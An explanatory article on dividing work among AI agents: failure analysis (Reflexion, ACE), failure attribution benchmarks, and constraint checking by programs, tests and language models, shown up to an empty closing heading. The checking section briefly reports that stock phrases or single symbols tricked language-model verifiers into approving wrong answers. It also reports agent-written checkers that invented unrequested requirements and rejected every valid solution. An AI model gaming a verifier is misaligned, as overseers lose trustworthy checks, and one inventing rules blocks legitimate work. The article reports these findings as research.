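# Dividing cognitive labour among AI agents: acting, analysing failures, searching and checking constraints

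## What does it mean to divide thinking work among AI agents?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs that work together on one task. In most current systems, each program is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Each has its own instructions and record of the work so far, and ordinary software passes messages between them. Dividing cognitive labour means giving these programs different parts of the thinking. One attempts the task, another works out why attempts fail, others look for different approaches, and another checks results against the rules.

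Such teams vary widely in size. A common small design has a Planner that breaks the problem down, an Executor that carries out the plan and a Reviewer that criticises the answer. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tests a team like this on competition mathematics and college science problems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team at the AI company Anthropic, in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They had some help from an earlier proof, including a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results already completed.

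Anthropic now advises some of its customers to use fewer agents. According to its *Building agents* (2026), a single agent frequently did better work than a group of specialised agents, and often cost less, in comparisons across several companies' systems.

### Agents and what surrounds them

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model receives text and writes a reply. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or search the web, software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then continues until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit set by the developer.

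A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long jobs fill it up. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, every file an agent reads and every tangent it explores stays in the window, which makes the agent slower and more expensive to run.

A trajectory is the full record of a run. Anthropic also calls it a transcript or trace, and includes the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in it. When a team of agents works on a problem, the trajectory can cover the whole team's run.

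A role prompt is the set of written instructions that gives an agent its part of the work. Yang and colleagues treat it as a contract, with clauses for what the agent must do, such as break the problem into steps, and what it must not do, such as give a final answer. The prohibitions turn a list of duties into a division of labour. But a model may ignore the contract, since it is only text. In one version of their experiment, the researchers enforced it by giving the Planner a message format with no field for a final answer.

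An external evaluator is a source of feedback outside the team, such as a test suite, a proof checker or an answer key. Yang and colleagues used a language model that had access to the correct answer. It returned a pass or a fail, and added a hint after a fail.

### The roles, and a timetable

Developers use many names for the same few jobs:

| Role | Job | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Attempts the task | Generator, executor, solver |
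| Failure analyst | Reads a failed attempt and states what went wrong and what to do differently | Reflector |
| Searcher | Finds many different approaches or sources, without finishing any one of them | Often just "subagent" |
| Checker | Decides whether a result meets the stated constraints | Verifier, reviewer, critic, judge |
| Lead agent | Splits the work and assigns the parts | Orchestrator, coordinator, planner |

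Few systems have all five, and one agent often does two of the jobs. For instance, the verifier in the "generator-verifier" loop described in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) does a checker's job when it accepts or rejects an output, and some of a failure analyst's job when it writes feedback for the next attempt. The two jobs are still different, as a small example shows.

Suppose a conference has twelve talks, three rooms and four one-hour slots, starting at nine. That makes exactly twelve places, so each place must hold one talk. Talks 2, 5, 9 and 11 need the large screen in the main hall, and the other eight can go in any room. Some speakers can come for only part of the day.

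The lead agent gives these rules to the actor, which works through the talks in order. It puts talk 1 in the hall at nine, and talks 2, 5 and 9 in the hall's other three hours. When it gets to talk 11, the hall is full, so it puts talk 11 in at nine as well. The checker compares the timetable with the rules and rejects it because the hall has two talks at nine. The actor tries again and moves talk 1 to another room, but then it gives the free hour in the hall to talk 3 and puts talk 11 in the same hour.

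The checker was right both times, but the actor repeated the same kind of mistake. The failure analyst reads the trajectories of both attempts to find the cause. Four talks need the hall and the hall has only four hours, so putting any other talk there guarantees a double booking. The actor keeps doing this because it follows the order of the list. The failure analyst writes a lesson telling the actor to place talks 2, 5, 9 and 11 first on the next attempt.

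This fixes the double booking, but the four talks can go into the hall in 24 orders, and some will not suit the speakers who have to leave early. An actor that always starts from the same order may keep reaching the same dead end, so a searcher proposes several starting layouts. One might begin with the speakers who leave early, and another might group the talks by subject. The actor then tries to complete these layouts.

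Once the checker approves a timetable, the lead agent sends it to the venue's booking system, which is the external evaluator. The system may reject the timetable for a reason none of the agents could have known, such as a room being closed for repairs.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were dividing work this way long before language models existed. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built a system in which two learning components balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart. One component chose the pushes. The only outside feedback was a failure signal, which came when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. This signal was hard to learn from because the push that caused the failure could have come much earlier, so the other component, the "adaptive critic", learned to evaluate each moment along the way.

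This design became known as actor-critic learning. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains that the critic learns to predict the total reward still to come:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each future step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The critic uses its predictions to score the actor's latest action, with higher scores for better actions. The score doesn't show what the actor should have done instead. A failure analyst built on a language model can explain that in words, as with the advice to place the hall's talks first. Reflexion, a 2023 system in which an agent writes itself lessons after a failure, works this way.

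Another ancestor is the blackboard system. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a program from the 1970s that recognised connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly. It consisted of independent programs called knowledge sources, one of which might recognise words while another parsed phrases. Each wrote its guesses, with a credibility rating, to a shared database called the blackboard rather than calling the other programs directly. A new guess there could trigger another program. If the system could not distinguish "till" from "tell" by sound alone, it could keep both guesses until evidence from the rest of the sentence favoured one. A scheduler gave computing time to the most promising steps first. The 1,000 agents in Martin's account also worked through a shared database,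 which they used to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

Teams of role-prompted language models arrived in 2023, with systems such as ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen. The agents in such teams are often the same model with different instructions, whereas Hearsay-II's programs contained different knowledge.

### Different instructions, different models, different information

"Specialised agents" can mean several things. If a developer instructs a second copy of the model that wrote the timetable to look for mistakes, the two agents differ only in their instructions. The developer could also use another company's model as the checker, or give the checker the speakers' calendars, which the actor has never seen. These changes may have quite different effects, and a developer who makes two of them at once can easily credit the wrong one.

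Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of role prompts by having the same model play all three agents and comparing teams with and without the prompts. The prompts clearly changed who did what. All three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12 percent of first rounds with the prompts, but in at least 85 percent without them, so the team without prompts had become three solvers working one after another. However, that team's first submitted answer was no less accurate. The researchers point out that when one model plays every part, a Planner that solves the whole problem adds no new ability to the team.

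The same experiment shows how the effect of instructions can be confused with the effect of information. The evaluator's feedback reached the agents through a slot in their role prompts, so deleting the prompts also deleted the feedback. Most of the apparent benefit of roles came from this feedback. With one model, gemma-4, the team with roles and feedback went on to correct 22 percent of the problems it first got wrong, while the team with neither corrected only 5 percent. When the researchers restored the feedback without the roles, the figure rose to 61 percent.

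Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that an agent with 20 or more tools often has trouble picking the right one, and recommends splitting a large set among agents when the tools fall into clearly separate areas. It also supports splitting work by instructions alone when jobs need opposite behaviour, such as rigid rule-following for compliance checking and flexibility for brainstorming.

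### Four reasons for splitting the work

Developers and researchers give four main reasons for using several agents, and each depends on conditions that a particular task may not meet.

A separate agent can start with a clean context. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a fault. The order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), all of which stay in the context window during the diagnosis. A second agent could read the history and send back a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. This helps only if the irrelevant text would make the model's answers worse and the summary includes everything the main agent needs. A complete summary is hard to write when the parts of a job are closely connected. Anthropic compares repeated handoffs to a game of telephone, because each one loses some of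 the message.

Checking may also be easier than producing. There are about 479 million ways to put twelve talks into twelve places, and the actor has to find one that breaks no rules. The checker only has to compare one timetable with the rules, which an ordinary program could do without knowing how the actor arrived at it. This advantage depends on having clear rules. Anthropic warns that a checker told only to decide whether an output is good will tend to approve whatever it gets. Judging a creative approach to a problem may also be as hard as coming up with it.

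Several agents working in parallel can explore more than one agent can. In Anthropic's research tool, a lead agent splits a question into parts, other agents search separately, and the lead agent combines their findings. The philosopher Philip Kitcher similarly argued that a scientific community may do better if its members spread out over rival approaches. For this to work, the parts of the task have to be fairly independent, the agents have to look in different places, and the team has to be able to recognise a good result when one of them finds it. Anthropic considers tasks with many dependencies between agents a poor fit, and notes that most coding tasks have fewer parallel parts than research does. The result also has to justify the extra tokens, since Anthropic estimates that a team typically uses 3 to 10 times as many as a single agent on an equivalent task.

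The last reason is that a second agent may catch the first one's errors, provided the two make different errors. Suppose the actor gets 20 percent of timetables wrong and the checker misjudges 10 percent of them all. If their mistakes are independent, the checker approves a tenth of the wrong timetables, so 2 percent of all timetables are wrong and get through. But if the same cases are hard for both agents, so that the checker misjudges only timetables the actor got wrong, it approves half of the wrong ones, or 10 percent of the total, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

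So the important factor is how much the agents' errors overlap, and giving the same model a new role prompt may not change this overlap much. Repeated attempts by one model can still differ. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, nearly every agent solved the whole problem when there were no role prompts, and the first answers from the model gpt-oss were about five percentage points more accurate than with role prompts. They suggest that the extra solutions may have given the team more chances to be right, but did not test this.

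## How does one agent turn another's failures into lessons?

A failed run usually produces a long trajectory and a very short result, such as a failed test or a rejected booking. The failure analyst has to use both to write a lesson that makes sense without the trajectory. The system then has to store the lesson and put it in the actor's prompt for later attempts.

### Reflexion: a note for the next attempt

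*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) turns failures into lessons through a loop with three parts. An actor attempts the task. An evaluator scores the trajectory, often as just a pass or a fail. After a fail, a self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a short reflection on what to do differently. The software adds this reflection to the actor's prompt and starts the task again. It keeps only the last one to three reflections so that the prompt fits in the context window. The language model never changes, so the system stores what it learns only in these reflections.

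One of the paper's examples comes from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The actor has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. After opening several drawers, it reaches desk 1, which has both a mug and a lamp. It takes the mug to desk 2, which has no lamp, and twice tries to use one there. Nothing happens and the run fails. According to the reflection, the actor should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, the actor goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

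Knowing where the lamp was helped the actor succeed. The order of the search was probably not the real problem, because the lamp was in front of the actor when it picked up the mug, and the successful attempt still took the mug first. So a reflection can work even when its account of the cause is doubtful, at least if the next attempt is at exactly the same task.

With reflection, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, while an agent that started again without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven. The evaluator was a simple rule that called for a reflection if the actor kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. In another experiment, on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues compared a written reflection with a plain copy of the last trajectory in the prompt. The score was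 8 percentage points higher with the reflection, so the analysis helped more than the record alone.

They also tested the system with parts removed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60 percent of them. When it also wrote its own tests and reflected on its failures, it solved 68 percent. With only the tests, it solved 60 percent. With only the reflections, it solved 52 percent, because it could not tell when a program already worked and went on to damage it. Each change from 60 percent is only four problems, but later systems also depend on judging correctly whether an attempt succeeded.

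Shinn and colleagues tested reflection on WebShop, a simulated online store, but stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not useful. They concluded that the method fails on tasks that need a lot of varied exploration. Starchat-beta, a small open model, also gained nothing from reflection on programming problems.

Tests published in 2026 are less favourable, but they are also harder because reflection has to help within a single attempt. In *ReflexGrad*, Kadu and Krishnan (2026) gave GPT-5 the ALFWorld tasks with no worked examples and at most 15 actions. Reflection raised its success rate from 46.3 to 53.0 percent. Adjusting the agent's instructions every three steps instead raised it to 69.4 percent, and combining the two methods raised it to 88.1 percent. The combined method uses the frequent adjustments to deal with small mistakes and reflects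 only after five steps in a row with little progress.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found no benefit from reflection. It tested four older models on 40 solvable planning tasks, and reflection never beat the ordinary agent loop. For GPT-4o, reflection lowered the success rate from 40% to 35%. But the agent reflected only after a badly formed command. About two thirds of the runs ended because of a well-formed action that broke the task's rules, before the agent could reflect on it. The result is therefore weak evidence against reflecting between attempts, which is what Reflexion was built for.

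### ACE: a memory of numbered lessons

A note about the lamp on desk 1 is useless in a different house. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, designed a system called ACE to collect lessons that carry over to new tasks. It keeps them in a "playbook", which becomes part of the actor's prompt, and divides the work among three agents:

- The Generator is the actor. It attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt, and marks which entries helped and which misled it.
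- The Reflector is the failure analyst. It reads the trajectory, together with any error messages or correct answers, and draws lessons from successes as well as failures. It can revise its analysis for up to five rounds.
- The Curator turns the Reflector's lessons into a few short entries for the playbook.

Each entry has an identifier, a short text, and counts of how often it was helpful and how often it was harmful. The text might be a strategy, a fact about the field or a common mistake. In the conference example, entry 14 might read "Place talks that need a particular room before talks that can go anywhere", with a helpful count of six and a harmful count of one.

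The Curator writes new entries, but ordinary code adds them to the end of the playbook and updates the counts on the old ones. To remove duplicates, the code converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the entry's meaning, and merges entries whose embeddings are very close. It can do this after every update or only once the playbook no longer fits in the context window.

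ACE can build its playbook in advance by working through a set of training tasks up to five times. It can also attempt each new task with the current playbook and update the playbook afterwards.

### Why rewriting the whole memory fails

A simpler design has a model rewrite the entire memory after each task to include the new lesson. An earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, works this way, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues tracked it through a run on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email and payments. By step 60 the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent scored by an agent with no memory.

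The researchers call this loss of lessons context collapse. In each rewrite, the model must reproduce thousands of words unrelated to the latest task, and models tend to shorten long texts. The next rewrite starts from the shortened version, so the lost lessons cannot come back. ACE's Curator writes only the new entries, so it can't accidentally drop old ones.

A single dramatic run could be bad luck, but the researchers also tested ACE with full rewriting in place of small edits. On AppWorld's normal test set, the average of two scores was 53.3 with no playbook, 56.9 with a rewritten playbook and 70.3 with small edits. Most of the benefit of keeping lessons therefore depended on storing them through small edits.

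### What the playbook gains, and from which part

The table gives the main results with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. The AppWorld figure averages four scores, covering both normal and harder tasks. In FiNER, the model labels items in financial reports with one of 139 types, and in Formula, it does financial calculations.

| Condition | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
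| Playbook built in advance, Reflector sees correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| Playbook built in advance, no correct answers | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Learning on the job, no correct answers | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

On AppWorld, removing the correct answers lowered the score by only about two points. The agent's code either runs or produces an error, so the Reflector can still learn a good deal about what went wrong. A wrong label in FiNER produces no error. Without correct answers, the gain on FiNER almost vanished, and when ACE learned as it worked, the model did worse with the playbook than without one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that misleading signals had polluted the playbook. Similarly, in the Rust experiment, reflecting without tests made results worse.

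The same model played all three roles in these experiments, so the gains cannot come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one. Whether they come from having three roles is less clear. After one pass through the training tasks, ACE averaged 56.8 on AppWorld with the Reflector and 55.1 without it, compared with 42.4 for the agent with no playbook. On one of the two scores for the harder tasks, the version without the Reflector was slightly ahead. That version presumably left the Curator to draw the lessons itself, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of analysing failures, but it suggests that giving the analysis to a separate agent added only a point or two.

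The quality of the Reflector also mattered less than one might expect. On FiNER, with DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other two roles, accuracy was 76.6 percent with a weaker model as Reflector and 78.5 percent with a stronger one. When the researchers had the Reflector write deliberately harmful lessons at every fifth step, accuracy was still 76.1 percent. It fell below the accuracy of the model without a playbook, to 66.7 percent, only when the lessons were harmful at every step. But correct answers were available in these tests, which makes failures much easier to analyse, and false lessons can persist and spread when nothing contradicts them.

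Analysing failures took a fairly small share of the tokens. In one pass through 90 AppWorld tasks, ACE used 39 million input tokens, and the Reflector and Curator together accounted for about a fifth of them. GEPA, a competing method that repeatedly rewrites and tests whole prompts, used 204 million. ACE's playbook then more than doubled the input per task, from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000, because the actor has to read it at every step. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and in a test with GPT-5.1 this discount cut ACE's input bill by 83 percent.

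### A re-run with newer models

In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran ACE on AppWorld's 417 harder tasks. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, attempted the tasks, and the larger GPT-5.4 acted as the Reflector and Curator. Without any learning, the small model completed 67.5 percent of the tasks for $10. When ACE learned from all the tasks, the small model completed 74.9 percent for $116, of which $102 went on the analysis. When ACE learned from only a tenth of the tasks, the small model completed 69.9 percent for $31, which is too close to 67.5 percent to be sure that learning helped.

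ACE still helps in the re-run, but less than before. In the original experiments on the same harder tasks, a playbook built in advance raised completion from 41.5 to 57.3 percent. Newer models score much higher without a playbook and may already have much of the knowledge it would supply. Even averaged over six runs, the re-run's scores had standard errors of about one to two points, so the 1.7 points credited to the separate Reflector could easily be chance.

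Li and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5.4 to send tasks to the small model, study the results and improve the small model's instructions, without prescribing a Reflector, a Curator or a playbook. This setup completed 74.2 percent of the tasks for $21. GPT-5.4 handed out tasks in batches and read the grader's messages, but only selected parts of the failed trajectories. In five of the six runs it also wrote new tools for the small model, which ACE cannot do.

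This arrangement still has one agent acting and another analysing the failures, but it drops ACE's fixed procedure for the analysis, which runs the same two steps after every task whether or not there is much to learn. With a strong enough model in charge, that procedure seems to add cost but little benefit.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

All of these systems rely on a model to find the mistake in a trajectory. Identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure is called failure attribution, and researchers study it as a separate problem. It is hard because a mistake often becomes visible long after it was made. Training agents raises a similar problem, called credit assignment.

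In the conference timetable example, the searcher reads an old floor plan at step 3 and reports that room B, like the main hall, has a large screen. At step 5, the actor puts talk 11, which needs a large screen, in room B. At step 7, the checker compares the timetable with the searcher's report and approves it. At step 8, the booking system rejects the timetable because room B has no large screen.

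The failure appears at step 8 and the bad placement is at step 5, but the cause is the outdated floor plan at step 3. The actor made a sensible choice with the information it had. If the failure analyst blames the actor, it might write "keep talk 11 out of room B", and on the next attempt the actor could put talk 9 there instead. If the analyst traces the problem back to the floor plan, it can tell the searcher to use the current one.

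Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the problem a precise form. Imagine correcting one step of a failed run and letting the run continue from there. If it would then have succeeded, that step is a decisive error. The step to find is the earliest one:

t* = min { t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success }

The responsible agent is the one that took step t*. In the timetable example, correcting step 5 alone would also have made the run succeed, but t* is step 3 because it came earlier. The definition also excludes mistakes that an agent later fixes, since correcting them would not change the outcome.

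The Who&When benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The best method tested identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 percent.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes language models' low scores largely to the assumption that each failure has a single cause. Several corrections might have prevented a failure, but a model that names a reasonable one gets no credit if the label names another.

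Other failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed failed runs on a benchmark that scores the final state of a database, looking for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Most of the failures had no such change, because the agent had left out a necessary action. A lesson from such a failure has to describe the missing action.

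### How accurate attribution is now

Progress on Who&When since then has come mostly from changing what the model reads. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) converts the log into a graph of which steps affected which, then searches the graph. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) finds similar links with less computation. Its program works backwards from the final result, connecting two steps if one agent handed work to another or if the same number, identifier or phrase appears in both. In the timetable, "room B" would connect the rejected booking to the actor's placement and then to the searcher's report. The program keeps the connected steps in detail, replaces repeated text with references and adds a brief overview of the run. A model then reads this condensed log and identifies the decisive step in a single call.

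Luo and colleagues compared CoLFA with ten other methods on Who&When and on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. CoLFA found the exact step most often on both, with two different models. It beat the best competing method by only 2 to 3 percentage points, but it used 66 to 90 percent fewer tokens. For a system that analyses every failure, using fewer tokens may matter more than the small gain in accuracy. Finding the step is still harder than finding the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports markedly lower accuracy on steps for every method in its comparison.

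Some other results look much better but need more careful interpretation. Labelling real failures is slow, so newer benchmarks often create failures instead. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the altered run if it failed. The cause is therefore known for certain. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the inserted errors can be recognised without understanding the run.

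They tested this on 311 runs of an agent in a text game, each with an inserted error. In one, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step notes that the book is not there. A simple word-counting program found the error in all 311 runs, even though it looked at each step in isolation and spotting such an error should require comparing steps. Three general-purpose models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, found it in only 56 to 59 percent. Inserting the error had left traces in the wording and removed the agent's written reasoning from every later step.

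Small models trained on these runs learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. They scored almost 100 percent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points. A developer who chose a failure analyst by benchmark score would have picked one of the trained models, which would have blamed the wrong steps in ordinary use.

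Xu and Gao got a fairer picture from another benchmark, using 55 failures that agents had produced on their own. A word-based program found the first faulty step in 20 percent of them, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found it in 54.5 percent. The sample is small and the runs differ from those in Who&When, so these results cannot be compared directly with the 14.2 percent of 2025. But they suggest that a general-purpose model still misses the exact step in nearly half of such cases.

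A failure analyst may not always need to identify the exact step where a run went wrong. *VERSE* (2026) inserted known faults into solved runs and asked a model to diagnose 1,354 of the resulting failures. The model named the exact step in 36.9 percent of cases and came within one step in 57.3 percent. Its first guess at the type of fault was right 62.0 percent of the time, and its list of candidates included the right type 98.7 percent of the time. Knowing the type may be enough to write general advice for a playbook, but going back to repair the run or deciding which agent should get the advice requires knowing the step.

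## How does a separate agent check constraints, and how far can its verdict be trusted?

A failure analyst depends on the checker to identify failed attempts before it can explain them. A checker can err by approving a wrong result or rejecting a right one. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong results it approves, and its true acceptance rate is the share of right results it approves. Both rates depend heavily on whether the checker uses a formal program, a set of tests or a language model's judgement.

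### Programs, tests and models as checkers

The most reliable checkers are programs that apply a complete set of formal rules. A proof checker confirms that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so a computer can check the 1,000 agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A plan validator goes through a plan in order, confirms that each action is possible at that point, and then compares the final state with the goal. A short program could check the conference timetable for double bookings and for talks in rooms without the screen they need. Researchers call such a program sound if it never approves anything that breaks its rules.

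A validator judges only the plan it receives. If five one-hour talks needed the main hall, which was free for only four hours, the validator would reject every timetable but never report that the task was impossible. A constraint solver could prove that by working systematically through every possible assignment. Language models seldom recognise impossible tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten among their 50 planning tasks, and the models recognised them in under 10 percent of runs.

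A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so it catches only the mistakes that those inputs expose. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a patch for a bug that drops the timezone from timestamps. The patch could pass its own test and still break other parts of the software that rely on the old format. Running the whole suite would catch that, but it could not show whether the patch fixes the reported problem or only passes its own test.

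A language model with a written rubric can apply rules that are hard to program, such as "avoid scheduling talks on similar subjects at the same time". But it can misjudge even a clear rule, and irrelevant text can change its verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on verifiers, describes experiments in which single symbols or stock opening phrases were enough to get a verifier's approval. It reports resulting false acceptance rates of 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B, 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 6.0 percent for o1, all older models.

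None of these checkers can enforce a rule that nobody has stated. Suppose the same person gives talks 4 and 7. If the rules don't mention this, a program will approve a timetable that puts both talks at ten o'clock in different rooms. Similarly, Chang (2025) found in *MACI* that when GPT-4o and DeepSeek planned a family's Thanksgiving dinner, they left out things the instructions had not mentioned, such as the time it takes to collect luggage. Chang's design includes a "common sense" agent that looks for unstated constraints and adds them to the plan's requirements. A language model may be useful for finding these constraints even if a program does the final check.

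Language models can also write the checking program, which carries the opposite risk of adding rules the user never wanted. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 36 setups in which agents wrote checkers from a task's description. In all 36, the checkers were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the wrongful rejections examined came from checkers that rejected every solution they were given, and the researchers traced these to requirements with no basis in the task. The agents had often tested their checkers only on solutions that met the invented requirements, or had never confirmed that the checker could accept anything.

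### LLM-Modulo: a model proposes and outside checkers decide

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a general design in which outside critics evaluate a language model's plans. The model proposes a plan and translates it into the format each critic needs. "Hard" critics, such as plan validators, check correctness, while "soft" critics, which can be language models, comment on style and preferences. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The feedback can be a bare rejection, one specific fault, a full list of faults or a suggested repair.

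The loop ends when all the hard critics approve, so an approved plan is certain to satisfy their rules. Kambhampati and colleagues note that the plan is correct only according to the critics' model of the world. People are therefore still needed outside the loop, where experts help write the rules once for each field and users help complete the description of each problem.

The checkers can't guarantee that the model will ever propose a good plan. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of problems in Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given arrangement. Feedback from a validator raised the success rate to 82 percent within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions, the success rate with feedback reached only about 10 percent, because the model rarely came up with a plausible plan.

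The claim in the paper's title looks weaker now that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' best setup has written valid plans for 78 percent of the solvable tasks without an outside checker. But it failed on the other 22 percent, which is a good reason to keep an outside checker. Adding a language-model critic to an agent that acted step by step did not help in their tests.

Afoud and Wu combined the two kinds of checker in a small pilot. Simple programs first check each result, for example that the answer is of the right type, and a language model can then judge whatever passes. An agent that uses up its attempts must decline to answer. Afoud and Wu tested the system with a small model on questions that require linking four facts. The agents without checks answered none of ten and usually kept searching until they hit a limit. With program checks and no planner, the agent answered eight of ten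 and declined the other two.

The pilot is weaker evidence than it sounds. The ten questions were five questions asked twice, and the second pass exactly repeated the first, so the real score is four out of five. The checked agents also had software that stopped them from repeating a search. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that the software alone might explain why the agents didn't get stuck.

Across the pilot's 47 runs, program checks led to eight of the nine corrections without using any model calls. The language-model judge rejected all five plans it saw, usually because a plan did not guarantee that two things were the same, which no plan could guarantee in advance. The programs also missed some faults. In one run, a step that needed a region received a person's name from the step before. Each result passed its own check, and no rule compared the two. The judge caught one fault that the programs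 had missed, an agent giving a placeholder as its answer, but the researchers found that three lines of code could catch it in future. They suggest using a model during development to discover such faults, then writing a program check for each one that recurs.

### Models checking their own work

Early experiments on self-checking went badly. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two, because the model sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Accuracy rose to 97.5 percent when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. They note that some of the gains reported for Reflexion also relied on using correct answers to decide when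 to stop.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4 checking its own answers with a sound program checking them. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved in each task. In Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and in graph colouring, it has to colour a network so that no two connected points share a colour.

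| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program replies "right" or "wrong" | Program checks up to 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocks World | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Blocks World, disguised names | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Self-checking made results worse in three of the four tasks. In a separate test on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, so the loop threw away good answers and often ended on a bad one. In the last column, the model received no feedback and answered the same question again until the program accepted an answer. This kept most of the benefit. The main exception was Blocks World, where naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87 percent.

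Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and found that strong newer reasoning models, such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. One likely reason is that they already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The typical checking mistake also seems to have changed. GPT-4 mostly rejected right answers in the graph-colouring test, but in Lu and colleagues' experiments, the better a model was at solving problems, the more likely it was to approve its own wrong answers.

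*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for difficult, open-ended maths. Three leading models each judged the individual steps of their own solutions, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A checker that approved every step would score exactly the share of right steps, so this result shows only that the models did better than blanket approval. They may still have missed many of the wrong steps.

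### Judging household plans

The results look better when a model checks someone else's plan for a familiar activity. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) uses a Judge and a Planner to clean up 100 records of people carrying out household tasks in a simulator. The Judge marks unnecessary or contradictory actions and notes missing ones. The Planner then revises the sequence, and the two repeat this for up to five rounds.

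The researchers measured recall, the share of faulty actions that the Judge flagged, and precision, the share of flagged actions that were faulty. They report up to 90 percent recall and 100 percent precision, but these figures come from different judges. With o4-mini as Judge, one pairing reached 90 percent recall and 80 percent precision. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100 percent precision but missed about a third of the faults. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance, with 89 percent recall and 99 percent precision. A program with hand-written rules reached only 22 percent recall in a single pass, because it is hard to write a general rule for whether picking up a remote control helps with cooking.

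These figures describe single actions, but a user usually cares about the whole plan. If a plan has three faults and the Judge has an independent 89 percent chance of catching each, it catches all three only 70 percent of the time. The Judges also missed objects that someone picked up long before they were needed, and one flagged the second plate as a repetition when a person was setting a table. Hariharan and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the sequences settled within three rounds, but this means only that the Judge had no more objections.

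People had made the mistakes in these plans, so the study can't show how well a model catches the mistakes that models make.

### How likely is an approved answer to be right?

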